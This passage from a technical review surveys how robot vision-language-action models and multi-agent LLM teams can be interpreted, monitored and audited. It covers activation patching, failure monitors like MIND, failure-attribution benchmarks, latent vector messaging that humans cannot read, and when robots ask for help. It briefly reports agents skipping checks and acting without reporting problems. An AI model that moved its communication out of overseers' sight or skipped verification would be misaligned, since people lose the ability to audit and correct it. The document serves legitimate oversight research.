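A negative number means the saved activations brought the prediction closer to a recorded demonstration. Measuring this directly takes a separate run for every layer and position, so the researchers mostly used attribution patching, an approximation that needs less computation. It multiplies the difference between the two sets of activations by the gradient, which estimates how much a tiny change in each activation would alter the error.

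The pair sampled 10,000 moments from recordings of ten simulated tasks and changed the instructions in five ways: substituting synonyms, using more general words ("fruit" for "apple"), reversing directions, naming objects that weren't in the scene, and removing the instruction. By the approximate measure, reversing directions had the largest effects in the early layers of both models. Naming absent objects had surprisingly little effect. In GR00T, it made about as much difference as using a synonym.

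The approximation was reliable only for GR00T, where its estimates correlated strongly with the results of exact patching (r = 0.946). They hardly correlated at all for π0.5 (r = 0.089). In several layers of π0.5, the approximation estimated that changing a direction would have almost no effect, but exact patching found a large effect with the opposite sign. A detailed map of π0.5 based on the approximation alone would therefore be misleading.

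Wulff and Cangelosi compared every prediction with the demonstration for the original instruction. If "left" became "right" in the instruction and the model correctly planned to go right, this counted as an error, just as it would if the new word had disrupted the plan. The results therefore show where words affect the planned movement, but not whether the model interpreted them correctly. No robot, real or simulated, carried out the movements.

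### Replaying one task inside another

Grant and colleagues inserted activations from one task throughout an attempt at another. In 1,968 pairs of simulated tasks with π0.5, the robot completed its assigned task only 2.6% of the time. In 99.6% of the pairs with a clear difference, its path looked more like the one from the task that supplied the activations. It reached for places where objects had been in the other scene. The effect was weaker in GR00T (57.0%) and SmolVLA (52.1%).

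The researchers repeated the experiment on a real UR10e arm with two tasks, putting a soft toy in a bowl and stacking blocks. Activations from the block task made the robot stack blocks in all 26 attempts, even though the instruction was about the toy. The reverse substitution worked in 18 of 26 attempts, and random changes of the same size worked in 1 of 48. When the researchers moved the object by 10 to 15 cm, the arm still went to where the object had been in all 50 trials.

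The team concludes that the VLA stores movements as fixed coordinates in the workspace. The result with the moved object is weaker evidence for this than it seems. The researchers inserted activations into the last two of the 18 layers in the part of π0.5 that produces movements, and they reused the random noise from which the model had generated the original movements. This nearly replays those movements, so we would expect the arm to go to the object's old position. Without the inserted activations, the robot went to the object's new position.

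The effect of inserting activations depends on which part of the network receives them. In four of five models, inserting them into the vision-language part, at the positions of the instruction, made robots pursue the right goal without any instruction. In SmolVLA, insertions into the part that produces movements were about three times as likely to send the robot along the other task's path as insertions into the vision-language part. Finding out which object a robot is after may therefore require looking in a different part of the network than finding out where its arm will go.

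### Choosing what to retrain

Activations can also guide changes to the robot's weights. Mitra, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Models via Few-Shot Demonstrations*, used them to choose attention heads to train. An attention head is a component that moves information between tokens, and the vision-language part of π0 or π0.5 has 144 of them. The method has three steps:

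1. Record each head's output throughout 20 demonstrations of a task.
2. For each moment, find moments in other demonstrations where the head's output was most similar, and average the movements that people made there.
3. Compare this average with the actual movement, and select the 20 heads with the smallest errors.

The team then trained the selected heads and the feedforward layers attached to them. On a real arm, this beat training all the heads in 9 of 10 comparisons (five tasks with each model). With π0, success at picking up a cube rose from 75% to 90%, and training took 189 minutes instead of 239. The exception was pressing a button with π0.5, where success fell from 90% to 85%.

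The paper lists better interpretability among the benefits, but the method only identifies heads whose outputs are similar when the correct movements are similar. It doesn't show what those heads compute. The feedforward layers were also essential. In one test, the success rate was 80% when they were trained along with the heads and 10% when only the heads were trained.

*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers* is more informative because it uses a feature to trace a habit to its source. The feature was active in π0.5 when a robot recovered from a failed grasp. The researchers found the moments in the training recordings when it was active, and trained a new version of the model that did not learn from those moments, which made up 1.38% of the training tokens. When a person closed the robot's gripper too early, the new version took much longer to reopen it. The delay rose from 3.13 to 12.93 seconds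 according to the paper's table, but from 1.89 to 14.25 seconds according to its text. When no one interfered, the robot running the new version completed all 20 attempts at its normal task.

This is good evidence that the robot learned mainly from those recordings how to recover, but it doesn't explain why the robot reopened its gripper on a particular occasion.

### Explaining one failure

If a gripper closes just short of a bowl, an observer can't tell whether the VLA misjudged the bowl's position or decided to close too soon. Ahmed and colleagues designed MIND to tell such causes apart. It tracks named features while the robot works and raises an alarm when they differ too much from their pattern in successful attempts. For instance, if "gripper closing next" is active before "gripper near bowl", the VLA probably decided to close too soon.

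The alarm score is a weighted sum, so MIND can calculate exactly how much each feature contributed:

s − s̄ = Σ wⱼ × (zⱼ − z̄ⱼ)

Here zⱼ measures a feature's recent activity, z̄ⱼ is the average of zⱼ in successful attempts, and wⱼ is the feature's weight in the alarm. A language model turns the largest contributions into a short note.

In simulation with π0.5, MIND caught 99% of failures, compared with 95% for a monitor that used all the activations, and it raised half as many false alarms. On a real robot whose task was to put a pot on a stove and a lid on the pot, the best version caught 8 of 11 failures with one false alarm.

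Its diagnoses were much worse. The note gave the right type of failure in 15 of 48 OpenVLA attempts, about a third of the π0.5 failures in simulation, and 3 of the 8 real-robot failures that the team could score. The system's concepts didn't distinguish enough stages of the task. On the real robot, for example, it often confused a lid that the hand had never grasped with one that it had failed to place. The wording of the notes wasn't the main problem, since a simple rule applied to the same feature records did about as well.

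Even when the formula correctly shows why the alarm went off, it may not show why the robot failed. For example, if a bowl slips, the "bowl grasped" feature may switch off and contribute to the alarm, but the slip caused that change. To test whether a feature caused the failure, researchers would have to restore it and see whether the robot then succeeded.

### Insight without asking the robot to wait

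These methods can make a robot readable without requiring the VLA to write out its reasoning or express its plan as a program, or a person to approve its steps. A person could set a speed limit in advance and let a controller apply it while the robot worked alone, so the robot would have just as much autonomy as before.

Reading and steering a model requires access to its weights and activations, which the owner of a robot with a closed model may not have. Researchers also need to test the methods again on every model, since a feature that moves the arm right in one VLA may move it left in another. Ahmed and colleagues used a simulator to label every moment with facts such as whether the robot had grasped the bowl, but on the real robot they needed arm measurements, hand sensors and image software to produce similar labels.

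Most of the experiments involve short tasks, such as moving one or two objects on a table. A robot doing an afternoon of housework might put a bottle of vinegar where the water usually goes, long before anyone notices the result. MIND's alarm uses averages over recent camera frames, so it could miss the link between the mistake and its result even if every feature were labeled correctly.

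## Do agents' messages show why a team acted as it did?

When several language models share control of robots, they usually coordinate by writing to each other, and a saved transcript may contain every request, plan and correction. But a team can fail because of something no agent wrote down, such as a detail that one of them saw but didn't mention.

### How robot teams coordinate in words

In *RoCo* (Mandi, Jain and Song, 2023), robot arms plan shared tasks through discussion. The language model GPT-4 writes each arm's messages. Its prompt describes the task, what the arm can do and what it can see, which may differ from what the other arms see. The arms take turns, and each message ends by either passing the discussion on or proposing a final plan, which is allowed only after every arm has contributed.

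Software then checks that the plan is in the right format and follows the task's rules, that the arms can reach their targets and would not collide, and, for some tasks, that the points along each path are safe. If the plan fails a check, the models get the reason and discuss the plan again. If it passes, a conventional motion planner works out the movements.

| Information | Who produces it | Who uses it | Do later rounds include it? |
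|---|---|---|---|
| What one arm can see | Software that describes the scene | That arm's model | No, a new description replaces it |
| Discussion | The arms' models, in turn | All the models | Yes |
| Final plan | The last model to write | Checking software, then the motion planner | Yes, as a list of actions the arms carried out |
| Reason for rejecting a plan | Checking software | All the models | It goes into the next attempt |
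| Exact movements | Motion planner | The arms | No |

Someone who saves only the discussion loses the description that each model worked from. If that description is wrong, a model can reason sensibly from it and produce a discussion with no visible mistake. When a real robot arm sorted blocks with a person, the main problem was an object detector that misidentified things. In one version of the task, the pair succeeded in 9 of 10 attempts when the person corrected these errors and in 7 of 10 when the person didn't.

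Mandi and colleagues also removed all earlier dialogue and actions from the prompts. The success rate fell from 95% to 0% for sweeping a floor and from 80% to 33% for making a sandwich, but rose from 75% to 100% for arranging a cabinet. Earlier rounds influence some decisions, but a reader can't tell which ones from a transcript.

A single planner that had every arm's information succeeded in 81% of attempts on average across the six tasks, compared with 75% for the arms that talked to each other. The planner did better on four tasks and worse on two.

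In *MALMM* (2024), the planner, coder and supervisor agents that control a robot arm get a new observation after each step, so a reader with a full record could compare the plan, the code and what happened next. In the indirect mode of LLM2Swarm, a system for robot swarms, a language model writes and checks the robots' program before they start. In the direct mode, each robot runs its own language model to communicate during the task, so an investigator would have to gather messages from the whole swarm.

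LLM-MARS uses a language model to turn an operator's command into a behaviour tree that assigns tasks to several robots. A separately trained version of the same model answers questions about what the robots did. If an answer contradicts the tree, the tree is better evidence because the robots followed it.

### The agent that fails may not be the agent at fault

Suppose a team has to bring someone a bottle of water. A scout robot looks for the bottle, a planner gives instructions, an arm fetches the bottle and a checker approves the result. This imaginary run goes wrong:

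| Step | Agent | Information it had | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scout | An image of a clear bottle with its label facing the wall | Told the planner that the water was on the left shelf |
| 2 | Planner | The scout's message | Told the arm to fetch the water from the left shelf |
| 3 | Arm | The planner's message | Picked up the bottle on the left shelf |
| 4 | Checker | The planner's message and the arm's report | Confirmed that the arm had taken the bottle from the left shelf |
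| 5 | Arm | The checker's confirmation | Gave the person a bottle of vinegar |

The failure becomes visible when the arm hands over the vinegar, but the arm followed its instructions. The scout had guessed what was in the bottle. A reader who had only the messages couldn't be sure that the scout had guessed, because someone might have swapped the bottles after it looked.

Finding the agent and the step responsible is called failure attribution. Who&When, a 2025 benchmark made from failed runs by teams of software agents, asks for the earliest step that would have saved the run if the agent had got it right. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, use the same definition, which amounts to:

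i* = min { i : the run succeeds if the agent's action at step i is corrected }

By this rule, the scout is at fault at step 1. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different rule for its benchmark, TraceElephant. If a later agent has the job of catching a mistake, the run is still recoverable until that agent misses it. The checker is then at fault at step 4 if its job included reading the label. Which agent is at fault can therefore depend on the rule, and may also depend on job descriptions that don't appear in the messages.

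Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, describe a real case in which a phone agent had information about what sort of username a login required but didn't pass it to the supervisor agent, which didn't request it. The supervisor's login attempts kept failing, and it eventually marked the task as failed.

### How often do people and models find the fault?

Cemri and colleagues studied seven multi-agent systems and sorted their failures into 14 types in a scheme called MAST. The published collection contains 1,642 transcripts. Expert annotators agreed closely on the type of failure, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, but this doesn't show that they would have agreed on which agent caused it.

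A failure type can also appear in a failed run without having caused the run to fail. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, point out that the MAST study often found verification failures in successful runs too. If a checker also skips its check in runs that succeed, a skipped check in a failed run's transcript isn't enough to explain the failure.

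Who&When contains 184 failures, 58 from a team that people designed and 126 from teams that software assembled. Its annotators were uncertain about 15% to 30% of cases. They initially disagreed on about 20% and settled these by discussion. For TraceElephant's 220 failures, initial agreement was 0.72 on the agent and 0.64 on the step, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance.

Some of the final labels are doubtful as well. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 of the Who&When cases and considered 14 of them uncertain. In seven, they found no clear error at the step the annotators had chosen. In nine, the team had tried several approaches, each of which could fail for its own reason. In five, the agents shared the blame. For example, one agent told another to click a button that didn't exist, and the second clicked something unrelated instead of reporting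 the problem.

GPT-5 found the labelled step in 53% of the 15 cases with clear labels but only 7% of the 14 with uncertain labels. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that models look worse than they are because benchmarks accept only one answer when several would be reasonable. That probably explains part of the low scores, but GPT-5 also missed nearly half of the clear cases.

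Models seem better at describing a failure in general terms than at locating it. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), models that read whole debates could sometimes recognise broad problems, such as a failure to reach consensus, but they struggled to connect a problem to a particular message or to judge whether a later reply had repaired it.

### Why explaining each agent doesn't explain the team

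In the vinegar example, a heat map might show which parts of the image the scout relied on, a list of influential words might explain the planner's instruction, and a log might show how the arm moved. Zhu and colleagues argue that even if every agent had such an explanation, the explanations would not together explain the failure. The explanations use different units, so an investigator can't compare a patch of pixels with a tool call and calculate which mattered more.

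Zhu and colleagues use SHAP values, a popular method for dividing credit among a model's inputs, to show the difficulty of finding which part of a system is at fault. The method compares results with different combinations of inputs present. For a robot's camera, planner and arm, it would compare eight combinations, but the robot can fetch water only when it has all three parts. If the full combination scores 1 and the others score 0, each part gets a third of the credit, whichever is most likely to make mistakes, so the result does not help find a fault.

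A mistake can be harder to trace when it happens early in a run. Zhu and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which an error in perception limits an agent's reasoning two steps later, affects its choice of tool after four steps and causes a visible failure after seven. Chen and colleagues found a similar problem in Magentic-One, a team led by an orchestrator agent. The attribution method found the right step only 8% of the time when the decisive mistake was in the first third of a run, compared with 19% for the middle third and 52% for the last. The other two systems they tested didn't show this pattern.

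The cause may also lie outside the conversation. An agent can store information and retrieve it much later, so the scout might have named the left shelf because of yesterday's note about where the water was. In that case, improving how it reads labels wouldn't solve the problem. Missing or limited tools can also cause failures. Ma and colleagues found that a web-browsing agent kept failing because it had no command for scrolling to the bottom of a page and couldn't process PDF files. After they fixed both problems, the team of agents could solve three cases in which rewriting instructions alone had been inconclusive.

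Earlier work can leave problems in the environment. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which coding agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when each attempt started from a correct copy of the software, but 36.5% when attempts started from the results of earlier repairs.

The same words can affect an agent differently depending on who seems to have written them. In another experiment that Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe, researchers gave a language model a false claim either as its own earlier thought or as information from a user, a tool or its memory. The model's rate of explicitly correcting the claim was 23 to 93 percentage points higher when the claim was not presented as its own thought. An investigator therefore needs to know both what a message contained and how the software presented it to the agent.

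*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) says that the cause of a failure sometimes can't be found by looking at an individual agent. In its example, a search returns outdated information, which leads to a plausible but wrong plan that another agent carries out faithfully. It also recommends leaving the cause undecided when the evidence fits several.

### Better records and causal tracing

The simplest remedy is to save what each agent received along with what it wrote. TraceElephant does this for every step and also records the agents' settings and their use of tools. Given this full record and the correct answer to the task, a model that could search the record identified the agent responsible for a failure in 65.9% of cases, but the step where it went wrong in only 30.3%. When Chen and colleagues removed the agents' inputs and settings, these figures fell to 54% and 17%. Builders who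 want to explain failures, or who have a legal duty to keep logs, would therefore lose information that helps explain failures if they saved only the messages.

Small changes to the format can help too. Ma and colleagues numbered the steps in the Who&When transcripts and reminded GPT-4o of the rules the annotators had followed. Its accuracy on transcripts from the team that people designed rose from 6% to 24%.

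Builders can also require messages to have a fixed structure. RoCo requires plans in a particular format, so its software can reject a plan before the arms move. In the vinegar example, a required field for "label visible" might have led the scout to report that it couldn't read the label. But the scout could also fill in the field incorrectly, and the planner would then receive the same false report in a structured format.

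Liao and colleagues try to recover the missing structure after a run. Their method, EMFA, maps which agents used information from which earlier steps. It traces the map backwards from the visible failure, then follows it forwards to mark where a mistake entered, spread or was corrected. It also looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. This leaves at most four suspect steps, and a language model judges which repair would have saved the run.

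The table shows how it performed on Who&When without access to the correct answers. CHIEF also builds a map of causes, while *AgenTracer* trains a small model on failures that researchers created or replayed.

| Method | Right agent, team designed by people | Right step, team designed by people | Right agent, teams assembled by software | Right step, teams assembled by software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
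| Random choice | 12.0% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| A model reads the whole transcript | 48.3% | 5.2% | 59.5% | 15.9% |
| AgenTracer | 63.8% | 20.7% | 63.7% | 37.3% |
| CHIEF | 72.4% | 29.3% | 68.8% | 45.6% |
| EMFA | 74.1% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |

Tracing information through the team works much better than reading the transcript, which was worse than chance at finding the step in teams that software assembled. EMFA's lead over CHIEF is less impressive, at two more correct steps out of 58 on the team that people designed.

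Larger datasets with more certain labels may help show which methods work better. *Who&When Pro* replayed the start of successful runs and then inserted an error, which produced 12,326 failures with a known cause. But an inserted error may be easier to find than a natural one, especially if the natural one is a detail that an agent left out.

### Changing one message and running the team again

EMFA only predicts how a repaired run would have ended, whereas Ma and colleagues test the diagnosis. Their system, DoVer, picks a step that may have caused the failure, edits the plan or an instruction at that point, and runs the team from there three times. The team then completed the task in 17.6% of runs on the harder web tasks, 27.5% on an easier set and 49.0% on maths problems.

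These tests can also show that a diagnosis is wrong. In one case, DoVer attributed the team's failure to a web-browsing agent not finding a file. The agent had already opened the file, and the team failed again after the agent followed a new instruction to open it. But 29% to 67% of the tests on web tasks, depending on the dataset, were inconclusive because the agents didn't carry out the edited instruction properly.

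A successful rerun doesn't prove that the edit made the difference, because language models vary their output and the team might have succeeded on a second try anyway. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, correct for this by also rerunning the original action from the same point:

effect of a repair = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action

In the vinegar example, an investigator could change the scout's message to "clear bottle, label not visible". If the team then brought water in eight of ten reruns, compared with one of ten with the original message, the effect would be 0.7. This would be good evidence that the scout's message mattered. But changing the checker's action might make the team succeed just as often, so the result wouldn't show that the scout alone was at fault.

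Canale and Soulis tested 13 models on 62 failures by single agents in a simulated retail office. The runs averaged 66 steps, and each model could replace one action. The largest improvement was 51.3 percentage points, but the differences between models were too uncertain to rank them reliably. Models that can explain a failure afterwards may still be poor at preventing it. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at repairing finished runs but the weakest of five models at intervening during a run.

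A rerun is useful only if it starts from the same conditions as the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored 24 saved states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. Copies of the same state always agreed with each other. But they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved files had left out the position in the random-number sequence that determined which tool calls would fail. When the researchers saved it too, the reruns matched the original. The final result was the same in every case, so checking only for success would have missed the problem.

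Physical robots are harder to rerun. If the arm has already poured vinegar into a glass, the vinegar will still be there after an investigator corrects the scout's message in the transcript. The transcript would then no longer match the kitchen, which could confuse the agents in ways the original run never would. The investigator would have to rebuild the scene as it was before the scout wrote its message, or use a simulator that reproduces what the scout's camera saw, including a label that faces the wall.

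## What changes when agents exchange vectors instead of words?

Language models that work as a team can exchange vectors instead of text. Software copies the vectors that one network has computed into another, which researchers call latent communication. This saves the time needed to write a message, but the team's transcript then contains lists of numbers in place of requests and corrections. If the scout robot in the vinegar example had sent vectors, nobody could have read in its message that it had identified the bottle as water.

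### From one network into another

*Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of 18 methods for exchanging vectors between agents, describes four stages. Software extracts vectors from the sender, aligns them with the receiver if necessary, transports them, and injects them into the receiver's computation.

Du, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space*, present Interlat, in which one agent plans and another acts. Before the planner chooses each token of its plan, the last layer of its network computes a vector. Interlat saves these vectors, h₁ to h_L. A small trained network called an adapter rescales them, and the software places them between two special markers in the actor's input, where a written plan would go:

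input = [e(x₁), …, e(xᵢ), h₁, …, h_L, e(xⱼ)]

Here e(x) is the vector that the actor normally looks up for token x, and xᵢ and xⱼ are the markers. Alignment is essential in this design, since removing the adapter cut success on familiar household tasks from 70% to 4%.

In LatentMAS, which Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, agents send each other their KV caches. A KV cache holds two vectors per token, a key and a value, for each layer of a language model, so that later tokens can refer back to earlier ones. LatentMAS puts the sender's cache in front of the receiver's own, layer by layer, as if the receiver had already processed everything the sender had. The agents are copies of one model, so they need no trained adapter. They also reason without writing text. A fixed matrix converts each agent's last vector to the right form, and the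 agent takes the result as its next input. Only the final agent produces text.

### Seventeen bits or 65,536

The usual argument for vectors is that they can hold more information. If a model has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, one token carries at most

log₂(128,000) ≈ 17 bits

A vector of 4,096 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, can hold up to

4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits

By this count, one vector can hold as much information as about 3,900 tokens. Liu and Du and colleagues both make this argument with slightly different figures.

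But this is only the vector's capacity. The sender computes the vector from what it has already read and seen, so the vector adds no new facts. If a bottle's label faces the wall, 65,536 bits won't reveal what is inside. The receiver may also need very little information. Choosing between the left and right shelves takes one bit, which a single word can supply. The receiver must also be able to use what it gets. Liu warns that a larger cache can even do harm if its layers or positions don't match the receiver's.

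In *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) show that an agent can send one layer of its cache instead of the whole cache without reducing the team's accuracy. To choose the layer, they gave a receiver the full cache and recorded its internal vectors, then repeated the run with one layer's cache at a time and picked the layer that changed those vectors least. Sending only that layer cut the amount of data sent by a factor of 28 to 36. On one test, accuracy was 23.3 percentage points higher than with the full cache. The results were roughly comparable to those of teams that exchanged text.

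### Faster messages, modest gains

Du and colleagues tested Interlat on ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent has 20 steps to finish a chore. The table shows success rates with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as the actor.

| What the actor received | Familiar tasks | New tasks | Time to produce the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-length vectors | 70.5% | 65.4% | 9.19 s |
| Eight vectors, sender not trained to be brief | 64.0% | 57.5% | 0.39 s |
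| Eight vectors, sender trained to be brief | 66.4% | 60.5% | 0.20 s |
| The plan in words | 64.3% | 62.4% | not reported |
| No message | 62.1% | 62.2% | none |
| Vectors from a different task | 61.4% | 61.9% | not reported |
| Random vectors with similar statistics | 65.7% | 64.9% | not reported |

The paper's headline result is a 24-fold cut in communication delay, from 9.19 seconds to 0.39, but it relies on messages of only eight vectors, which lost much of the benefit. On new tasks, the actor did slightly worse with these messages than with none, even when the sender had been trained to send short messages. Full-length vector messages did better than words, but a single agent trained on written plans came close, scoring 67.1% and 64.9%.

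On new tasks, random numbers did almost as well as the real message (last row), which weakens the claim that the actor understands the vectors. With two other models, the real vectors did better than random numbers by a clearer margin, so the result may be specific to this model.

Zou and colleagues report that LatentMAS answered 4 to 4.3 times faster than a team of agents exchanging written messages, with accuracy up to 14.6% higher, on nine tests of maths, science, common sense and programming. The average accuracy gain over written messages was much smaller, at 2.8% when the agents worked in sequence.

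### Does the receiver use the message?

A team can improve after it starts exchanging vectors even if the receiver ignores their contents. The extra computation might help, for example. In *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, Zhang and Emu (2026) tested whether the receiver uses the contents in LatentMAS by replacing the message just before it entered the receiver and keeping everything else the same. The table explains their measures for a scout that reports to a robot arm.

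| Measure | What it asks | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Positive signalling | Can an analyst tell from the vectors whether the scout's own answer was right? | The message and the known fact |
| Positive listening | Do the arm's predictions change when a message arrives? | The real message and none |
| Causal influence | Do they change if the message is about a different kitchen? | The real message and one from another example |
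| Content-attributable gain | Does the arm succeed more often with the right kitchen's message? | The same pair, scored by success |
| Self-substitution gap | Does the arm need the scout at all? | The real message and one the arm's model made itself |

A message can pass the test for signalling and fail the others, just as a letter can be full of news that nobody reads. Zhang and Emu define signalling but give no values for it in their results. Their main finding comes from splitting the overall effect of a message in two:

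real − none = (other example's − none) + (real − other example's)

| Model and test | Overall effect | With another problem's message | Added by the right content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, school maths | −1.0 | −6.2 | +5.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, school maths | +1.7 | +4.0 | −2.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, competition maths | +15.0 | +8.3 | +6.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, competition maths | +10.0 | +8.1 | +1.9 |

The figures are percentage points of accuracy. On competition maths, the larger model would have kept about four fifths of its gain if the message had been about a different problem. On school maths, the overall effect was near zero because two larger effects cancelled out.

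Messages that strongly affected the smaller model's output didn't reliably improve its answers. In several runs, the model's first predicted token depended heavily on which message it received, but overall accuracy didn't increase.

These tests used only 40 to 100 problems each, and some of the results are hard to reconcile. On competition maths, the larger model did no better with a message from itself than with no message, yet a message from a different problem raised its score by eight points. That test had only 40 problems, so the difference could be due to chance.

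### When only the sender knows

School maths is a poor test of communication because the receiver can often solve the problem alone. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (Cheng, Das and Ramnath, 2026), a larger audit, added a task that the receiver can't solve alone. The sender reads four invented facts of the form "invyqqz keeps signal word zevrlel". The receiver never sees these facts but has to say which of four names goes with a given signal word. The table shows three systems with the same receiving model, each tested on 1,500 questions.

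| System | Right facts sent | Another example's facts sent | Facts written in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| LatentMAS, whole cache | 100% | 11% | 100% |
| KVComm, 11 of 36 layers | 32% | 23% | 100% |
| C2C, cache translated from another model | 23% | 23% | 100% |

Guessing would give 25% accuracy. With the wrong facts, LatentMAS scored below that because the receiver relied on them. About 64% of its answers matched the other example. So LatentMAS does transmit facts, and false ones mislead the receiver. The test detected no facts passing through C2C, but Cheng and colleagues tried only its released version and don't dispute its published gains on other tasks.

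On ordinary benchmarks, where the receiver didn't need help, swapping the LatentMAS message for one from another example made almost no difference. For three sizes of Qwen3, any effect was smaller than the 2.8-point gain that Zou and colleagues had reported. On medical questions, blanking the message lowered scores by 14.7 points, but swapping it lowered them by only 0.4. The receiver apparently needed a well-formed cache in that position, regardless of its content.

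Robots' written reasoning showed a similar pattern, and it had more influence when the scene and instruction left the goal open. When any message worked equally well, a team that switched to vectors gave up a readable record and got no information about the task, although it may have become faster. But neither audit made the same swaps with written messages, so they don't show that written messages would have made more difference.

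### Robots that share what they see

Most of this work involves software agents, but Huang, Fang and Wang (*Be My Eye*, 2026) tested vector exchange between two physical Astribot S1 robots. A network compresses each robot's camera view into 32 vectors, which go into the other robot's vision-language-action model (VLA) alongside that robot's own images. In one test, one robot could see a person put a blue plate into one of three boxes, and the other had to choose the same box without having seen this. The second robot chose correctly in 7 of 18 trials without a message, 13 with 160 general-purpose image vectors and 16 with the 32 trained vectors.

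In a second test, one robot picked up a coloured marker and the other had to wait, then pick up one of the same colour. They then switched roles. The robots completed none of these sequences without sharing vectors and all 48 with sharing. The vectors therefore conveyed both the colour and the moment when the partner had finished.

Neither test included a robot that sent words. Which of three boxes holds the plate is less than two bits of information, and "middle box" would convey it. Vectors may still be quicker. Liu's condition for a worthwhile transfer is

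time saved > set-up time + size / bandwidth + alignment time + injection time

The 32 vectors take up 144 KiB, about 7,000 times as much as a ten-token sentence at 17 bits a token. They would arrive in 12 milliseconds at an assumed 100 megabits a second, while a model that writes 50 tokens a second needs 200 milliseconds to produce the sentence. The shorter delay could matter for robots that carry a cabinet together and must adjust continuously, but it would matter much less for choosing a box.

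*Latent Telepathy* (Wang, Zheng and Wu, 2026) compared vectors with a readable message in simulation. A stationary scout could see which of two corridors was blocked, and a second robot had to pick the clear one. The second robot succeeded 99.7% of the time with the scout's vector of 64 numbers, 98.8% with a single bit that gave the answer, and half the time without a message. With the raw camera image, which was 186 times as large as the vector message, it averaged only 81.9% because one of three training runs failed. When the researchers corrupted the vector, the trained robot went back to guessing, so it had been using the vector's content.

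A designer who knows in advance that only the blocked corridor matters can therefore have the agent send one readable bit, whether the corridor is blocked, and lose nothing. The case for vectors is stronger when nobody can list beforehand what a partner will need to know.

### Can a decoded message be trusted?

An investigator could train a probe to recover facts from the vectors, as Wang and colleagues did for the blocked corridor. Their first probe, trained on simulated images, did no better than guessing at whether a real camera showed the hazard. After they refitted it on 53 real images, it was right in all 102 live tests. The robot didn't drive during these tests, and they were easy enough that a simple count of red pixels was also perfect on those images. In a building without known answers to check against, the first probe could have produced confident but useless readings for weeks.

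Design choices affect how long a decoder stays valid. Wang and colleagues freeze the network that makes the vectors before any robot learns to use them, so a given scene always produces the same message. Huang and colleagues keep training theirs along with the robots' behaviour. This raised their score for partly and fully completed marker sequences from 83.3% to 100%. But the continued training can change what the vectors mean, so a decoder fitted earlier might no longer be accurate.

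Other evidence is less specific. *HyLaT* (2026), which mixes text with vectors, found that the vectors grouped by subject area. This could tell a reader that a message was about medicine, but not which diagnosis it contained. Huang and colleagues mapped which parts of the image their robots attended to, but caution that the maps don't show what caused an action. They describe the meaning of the shared vectors as "underexplored".

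As with probes inside a single robot, even an accurate decoder can show only what the vectors contain, not whether the receiver used it.

### Words for people, vectors between agents

Liu sees readability as the decisive advantage of words. People can use written messages to debug a team, review its safety and work alongside it. Agents from different companies can also communicate in words, even if their models have incompatible vectors or, as Du and colleagues note, don't expose their vectors at all. Liu recommends exchanging vectors only if the agents are closely linked, the user doesn't need to see the message, the models share or can learn a common format, and delay is a real constraint.

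According to Liu, the field has settled on a compromise in which agents use words for final answers and justifications, and vectors for the exchanges in between. This suits a user who only wants the result, but it is much less useful to an investigator, because mistakes often start in the exchanges. In the vinegar example, the last agent could say "Here is your water", and the error would be in a vector that the scout sent four steps earlier.

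For systems that need strict auditing, Liu suggests that each vector message come with a short written statement of its content. The scout might attach "clear bottle on left shelf, label not visible" to its vectors. Cryptography can prove that nobody has altered either part since the scout sent them, but not that the statement matches the vectors. The planner could still act on a guess that is in the vectors but missing from the statement.

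## When should a robot stop and ask a person?

A robot can act alone when one option clearly stands out and ask a person when several seem plausible. It may then move between Feng and colleagues' levels of autonomy several times during one job.

Choosing how much doubt should make a robot ask for help is difficult. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents a system called KnowNo. The user specifies how often the robot's plans must be right, and KnowNo sets the threshold from data using conformal prediction, a statistical method.

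### How KnowNo decides

Suppose someone asks for "a bottle of water" and there is both still and sparkling water on the counter. KnowNo works in four steps:

1. A language model reads a description of the scene and writes four possible next actions. The software adds a fifth, "an option not listed here", and shuffles them.
2. The model picks the correct option by giving a letter from A to E. Its probability for each letter is that option's score.
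3. The software keeps every option whose score reaches the threshold.
4. If exactly one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks the person.

The probability of a whole sentence depends heavily on its length, and scoring single letters avoids this problem. On simulated requests with vague numbers, such as "a few blocks", the robot asked for help 100% of the time when it scored sentences and 79% of the time when it scored letters.

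The threshold comes from a calibration set, a collection of example situations in which a person has marked the right option. For each example, the software calculates a nonconformity score:

κᵢ = 1 − f(xᵢ, yᵢ)

Here f(xᵢ, yᵢ) is the model's score for the right option yᵢ in situation xᵢ, so κᵢ is high when the model thought the right option unlikely. For N examples and an allowed error rate ε, the software sorts these scores and takes the k-th smallest as q̂, where

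k = ⌈(N + 1) × (1 − ε)⌉

The brackets mean rounding up. In a new situation x, the robot keeps the set

C(x) = { y : f(x, y) ≥ 1 − q̂ }

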